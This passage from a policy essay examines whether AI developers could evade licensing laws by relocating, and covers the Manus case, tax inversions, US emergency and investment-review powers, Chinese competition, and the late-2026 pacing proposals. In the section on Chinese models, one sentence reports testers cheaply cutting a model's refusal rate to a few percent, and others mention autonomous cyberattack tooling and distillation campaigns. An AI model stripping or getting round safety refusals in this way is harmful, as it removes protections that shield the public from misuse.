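China's Ministry of Commerce said in January that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese law, including rules on technology exports. The Financial Times reported that officials summoned two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them not to leave the country (Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance rather than a formal ban. China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about the reported ban (Caixin's *China Says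 It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026)).

On 27 April the Chinese government prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to reverse it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the decision was a single unexplained sentence that referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any particular company. Chinese law covers both direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and officials seem to have treated the technology and team as a Chinese business that Meta was buying through a Singapore company. Under Chinese law, neither Meta nor Manus could appeal.

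Meta complied. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In July a group including Tencent and Manus's original investors was planning to buy Manus back for at least $2 billion (The Business Times, *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder*, 2026). Manus announced in August that it would operate independently again. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million in October from investors including Tencent. Manus had also considered a joint venture incorporated in China that could lead to a Hong Kong listing.

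Beijing did not stop Manus from moving its headquarters and staff in 2025, but it intervened when an American company took control. Manus was still based in Singapore when the buyers were negotiating in July. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a home country can block a sale after a company leaves than that it can stop the company from leaving. China has since tightened its control over steps that come before a sale. *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026) reports that since 1 July companies have needed approval to transfer export-controlled technology and related data abroad.

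Singapore did not defend the Meta-Manus deal when China blocked it. Chee Hong Tat, a Singaporean minister, said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore (China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026)). If a developer moves to a small country to escape a licence, its new government may likewise be unwilling to risk a dispute with its old one.

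The Manus case is a limited guide to frontier licensing. Manus was a small company that built its product on other companies' models, so it had no large data centres to move. It was not trying to escape safety rules. Zhou says that Chinese start-ups usually create offshore structures to access foreign capital and to avoid limits on investment, data and technology exports. China's influence may also have depended partly on the founders' willingness to attend a meeting in Beijing, and founders with fewer ties to their home country could have stayed away.

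### American tax inversions

American companies have been moving their headquarters on paper for decades. In a tax inversion, an American company puts itself under a new parent company in a country with lower taxes, while its managers, factories and customers stay where they are. Ingersoll-Rand, a machinery maker, moved its legal home from New Jersey to Bermuda in 2001 but kept its main offices in New Jersey.

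Congress responded in 2004 with a test based on who owned the new parent. If the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the foreign parent, the parent counts as American for tax purposes. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, it counts as foreign but loses some of the tax benefits. The law makes an exception for a company with substantial business in its new home country. Later regulations require at least a quarter of the group's staff, assets and income to be there.

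Companies then moved their legal headquarters abroad by merging with foreign businesses large enough that their own shareholders would hold less than 80 percent of the combined company. Medtronic, which makes medical devices, became Irish in 2015 by buying Covidien, but kept its operational headquarters in Minnesota. Its former shareholders owned about 70 percent of the combined company. The Treasury restricted these mergers too. In April 2016 Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan two days after new rules removed much of the tax benefit. At the end of 2017 Congress gave companies less reason to leave by cutting the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent.

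A licensing law could use a similar test. A hypothetical developer worth $1 trillion would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $250 billion to bring its shareholders' stake in the combined company below 80 percent, and with one worth more than $667 billion to bring it below 60 percent. Few foreign companies are that large, and even fewer would want to merge.

Tax law already makes a simple exchange of shares expensive. American shareholders usually have to pay tax on their gains if together they receive more than half of the new foreign parent. If taxable shareholders had gains of $400 billion, a 20 percent tax would cost them $80 billion, sixteen times the $5 billion assumed earlier for relocating the company.

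Governments can also be slow to respond to inversions. The first major one took place in the early 1980s, more than twenty years before Congress adopted the ownership test. A licensing law would need such a test from the start, because a frontier developer could train several generations of models before legislators amended it.

### American powers over a departing company

The American government could also try to block a change in a developer's corporate structure. Redwood Research's argument that the government would stop a frontier developer from leaving relies partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or a foreigner has an interest. If an American developer put itself under a foreign parent company, the parent would have an interest in the developer's property, so the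 restructuring could make the act easier to use.

Before using these powers, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad. A dispute over a domestic licence is not obviously such a threat. Redwood Research notes that the government has interpreted the phrase broadly, and thinks it would probably cover the danger of frontier AI falling outside American control.

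Courts have sometimes limited how the act can be used. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the act exempts "informational materials". It is unclear whether that exemption covers model weights. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise President Trump's tariffs. Redwood Research considers that ruling less relevant because a tariff is a tax, and here the government would be forbidding a transaction. That distinction is reasonable, since the act explicitly allows the president to block and prohibit transactions.

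Redwood Research also contrasts stopping a developer from leaving with nationalising it, for which a president generally needs Congress's consent. The government might therefore be able to freeze a developer's foreign transactions but not force it to keep training models in the United States.

If a foreign company tried to buy an American developer, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could review the deal for national security risks, and the president could block it. Since 2018 the committee has also been able to review some foreign minority stakes in companies with critical technology. It has no general power to stop an American developer from opening a subsidiary abroad, and it might not be able to review a new foreign parent company if Americans owned most of it. A separate rule restricts American investment in some Chinese AI work, but it does not cover a subsidiary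 in Norway.

TikTok shows how long investment review can take. In August 2020, after a review by the committee, the American government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance did not reduce its stake below 20 percent until January 2026, according to Chambers. By then, Congress had passed a law barring the app from the American market unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court had upheld that law. The threat of losing the American market, rather than the original order, seems to have led ByteDance to reduce its stake.

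Export controls on technology can work much faster, as Anthropic found in June 2026, but the government lifted those controls before any court decided whether they were lawful. The Commerce Department removed its general classification for model weights in November, so a developer could probably send its weights to a Norwegian subsidiary without a licence unless officials imposed new controls.

The US government has not used emergency powers or investment review to stop a frontier developer from leaving, and none is known to have tried to leave. Other countries have some of the same powers. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since 2022, lets ministers block the sale of an AI company or its intellectual property, but it would not stop the company from hiring new researchers in California.

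Governments in democracies have the least power over founders who start again abroad. American law does not normally stop an engineer from resigning and taking a job in Paris. One narrow precedent for regulating what Americans do abroad is a rule that has required them, since October 2022, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A similar rule for frontier training could apply to American founders wherever they worked. However, the chip rule covers citizens and permanent residents, and some researchers at American developers are neither.

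## Whether China gains when other countries regulate

China could gain from another country's licensing law if Western developers moved to China, or if Chinese developers overtook companies that the law had slowed down. The second possibility is more serious because Western developers have strong reasons to avoid China.

### Why Western developers would avoid China

China has its own form of deployment licence. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service to the public. Providers are responsible for their training data and their models' outputs, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist them. The rules also require outputs to follow "core socialist values", so a Western company would have to censor any model it offered to Chinese users.

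Graylin and Rosenwasser, citing the state broadcaster CGTN, report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, or about 25 a month since the rules took effect in August 2023. They conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The count supports that conclusion for deployment licences, although it does not show how long each developer waited. It offers little evidence about development licences, because developers file before public release, not before training.

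A company that trained in China and sold only abroad might not need to file, but it would struggle to get chips. American export controls would apply to its chips in China. If it moved its headquarters there, they would also apply to new chips for its sites elsewhere. Even Alibaba and ByteDance went to Southeast Asia for better chips.

The Chinese government has also limited its own developers' choices. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it outperforms the domestic chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the clearest sign that China is not racing at full speed towards human-level AI. But they also explain that Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, which is consistent with accepting weaker models now to secure a domestic chip supply later. Either way, a Western developer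 that moved to China would have little reason to welcome the policy.

Political control would also deter developers from moving to China. The Chinese state holds "golden shares", which usually carry special rights, in leading AI companies. It forced the reversal of Manus's sale even though the company had already moved to Singapore. Its control over advanced models may be growing. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, July 2026) describes both the United States and China as tightening control over frontier models, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese ones. Such restrictions could prevent a Western developer that trained in China from selling its best model to its existing customers.

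### How far behind Chinese models are

In June 2026 David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, and Epoch AI's estimate for cyber capabilities was six to seven. But in November the Republican chairmen of two House committees wrote in a joint report that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas such as cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

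Their main evidence concerned Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But a five-month lag is close to the estimated six, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in the meantime. The comparison casts more doubt on whether six months is a safe margin than on the estimate itself.

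Displacement could harm safety as well as American companies' sales. Testers cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). If a licence delayed a well-protected American model and customers switched to a model like Zhipu's, the licensing country might become less safe.

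Older comparisons used test scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites data published in 2025 showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Such figures don't show how many months one country is behind the other, because two models' scores converge as both approach full marks, even if one developer is still as far behind as before.

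The reason China has kept up matters more for licensing than the exact size of the gap. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. A September advisory from three American security agencies said that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's knowledge. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue instead that American chip controls may have pushed China to build cheaper technology of its own. Both explanations could be partly right, but an American slowdown would hold back Chinese developers only to the extent that their progress depends on American models.

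### Why American companies use Chinese models

Some large American companies have already adopted Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three cases that the House committees examined:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
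- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The committees also reported that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, Graylin and Rosenwasser put the share of Chinese open-weight models at less than 2 percent in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably respond to prices more than companies with direct contracts do. Closed American models were also selling well, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

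Licensing cannot have caused this shift, because American companies turned to Chinese models while the United States had no licensing law. The June 2026 block may have encouraged some companies to look for alternatives, but Chinese models were already spreading in April, when the House investigation began. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that companies might choose these models for their capabilities, lower cost and greater customisation.

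Chinese developers can keep prices low partly because state funds and subsidised computing help them bear heavy losses. Removing American safety rules would not take away that advantage or give customers open models that they can adapt and run on their own servers. The leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models, and in the most recent independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

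A licensing law could worsen the shortage of American open models. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a cautious regulator might refuse to let American companies publish their most capable models while Chinese companies continued to do so. But much of the work businesses use open models for, such as summarising support calls, does not require a frontier model, and a law that exempted smaller models would leave American developers free to compete for it.

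The Chinese companies' commercial gain is also smaller than the usage figures suggest. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the developers may earn more later. DoorDash said it could replace most of the Chinese models it uses almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system might take six months.

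The government could also regulate the use of Chinese models in the United States. The House chairmen proposed keeping them out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers know which models a product contains. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified the model, and a regulator applying a market-access condition would have the same difficulty finding out which model a product uses.

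### How the form of delay changes the lead

All the numbers in this example are invented. A leading developer is eight months ahead of its rival, and each normally completes a new generation of models every six months. If a regulator stops the leader's work once for three months, the lead falls to five months. The lead stays at five months after the leader resumes work, because both developers again advance at the same pace.

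Suppose instead that a licence makes each of the leader's generations take eight months. The leader now works at 6 ÷ 8, or three-quarters, of its old pace. The rival makes a full month's progress each month, so it gains a quarter of a month on the leader:

8 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 32 months

After 32 months the leader has completed four more generations and the rival five and a third, so the rival has caught up. An extra two months per generation sets the leader back as much in the first year as a three-month pause would, and the loss keeps growing after that.

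The lead lasts longer if the rival learns from the leader's models. Suppose half of the rival's progress depends on those models and half on its own research. When the leader slows to three-quarters of its pace, the rival slows to (0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 1), or 0.875, of its own. The lead then shrinks by only an eighth of a month each month and lasts 64 months. A rival that depended entirely on copying would slow as much as the leader and never catch up.

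A delay that affects only release leaves the lead in development unchanged. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and a regulator reviews each finished model for two months while the leader builds the next one. Customers see the lead fall to six months, but it shrinks no further because every model is delayed by the same two months.

| Case | Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Lead after one year | Rival draws level |
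|---|---|---|---|---|
| One three-month pause | Full, after the pause | Full | 5 months | Never |
| Each generation takes eight months | 0.75 | Full | 5 months | After 32 months |
| The same, but half the rival's progress depends on the leader | 0.75 | 0.875 | 6.5 months | After 64 months |
| The same, but the rival depends entirely on the leader | 0.75 | 0.75 | 8 months | Never |
| Two-month review before release only | Full | Full | 8 months in the laboratory, 6 for customers | Never |

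China probably falls between the extremes, since its developers do original research and also learn from American models. Copying becomes less useful as a rival gets closer to the leader, so the rival might nearly catch up without passing it. The example also assumes steady progress. If developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, an early delay could set the leader back further than it does in the example.

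### The proposals of late 2026

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the heads of several leading AI companies called for limits on their own industry within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

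Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. In June he had supported giving the government power to block unacceptably risky releases, and he now wanted that power to cover training too.

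The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which VandeHei and Allen call a pause. A developer could still train and sell models during that time, but it couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. The rule would slow development without delaying release, the opposite of what a simple deployment licence would do.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement. These are median forecasts, and the group stresses that they are very uncertain. If Chinese developers were unaffected, the two-month delay would use up about a fifth to a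 third of the lead that Sacks described.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. Lifland expects that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it throughout, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week delay, by Lifland's estimate, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued in the meantime. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how much it shortens a lead.

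Amodei does not want the United States to stop development alone. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he doubts that a joint halt would last and prefers measures such as national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation.

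According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that America can accept some delay at home because its lead is large enough to allow precautions and it has other ways to slow China. In the invented example, if export controls and limits on copying held an otherwise independent rival to 85 percent of its normal pace, the leader's eight-month lead would last 80 months instead of 32. The AI Futures Project thinks this would not provide enough time. It believes making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China.

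Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs because each sells a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. In September he had said that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

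Sacks's point about costs is strong if the rules cover small models, but Amodei proposed legislation for frontier models. Congress might still extend the rules to small models, since safety advocates also worry about those that anyone can download and alter. If it did so but could not enforce the rules on small Chinese models, companies such as Airbnb would have another reason to choose Qwen over American models.

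Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. In September, Karpf (2026), a critic who favours regulation, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Stokel-Walker (2026) noted in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were reducing their commercial advantage.

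The waiting period is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because it would most hurt whichever American company had the best new model, while Chinese rivals could carry on. Limits on chips and distillation are easier to explain that way, since they would hold back Anthropic's cheaper competitors. But those limits would also help keep the waiting period from eroding the American lead, so Amodei would have reason to support them even if he cared only about safety.
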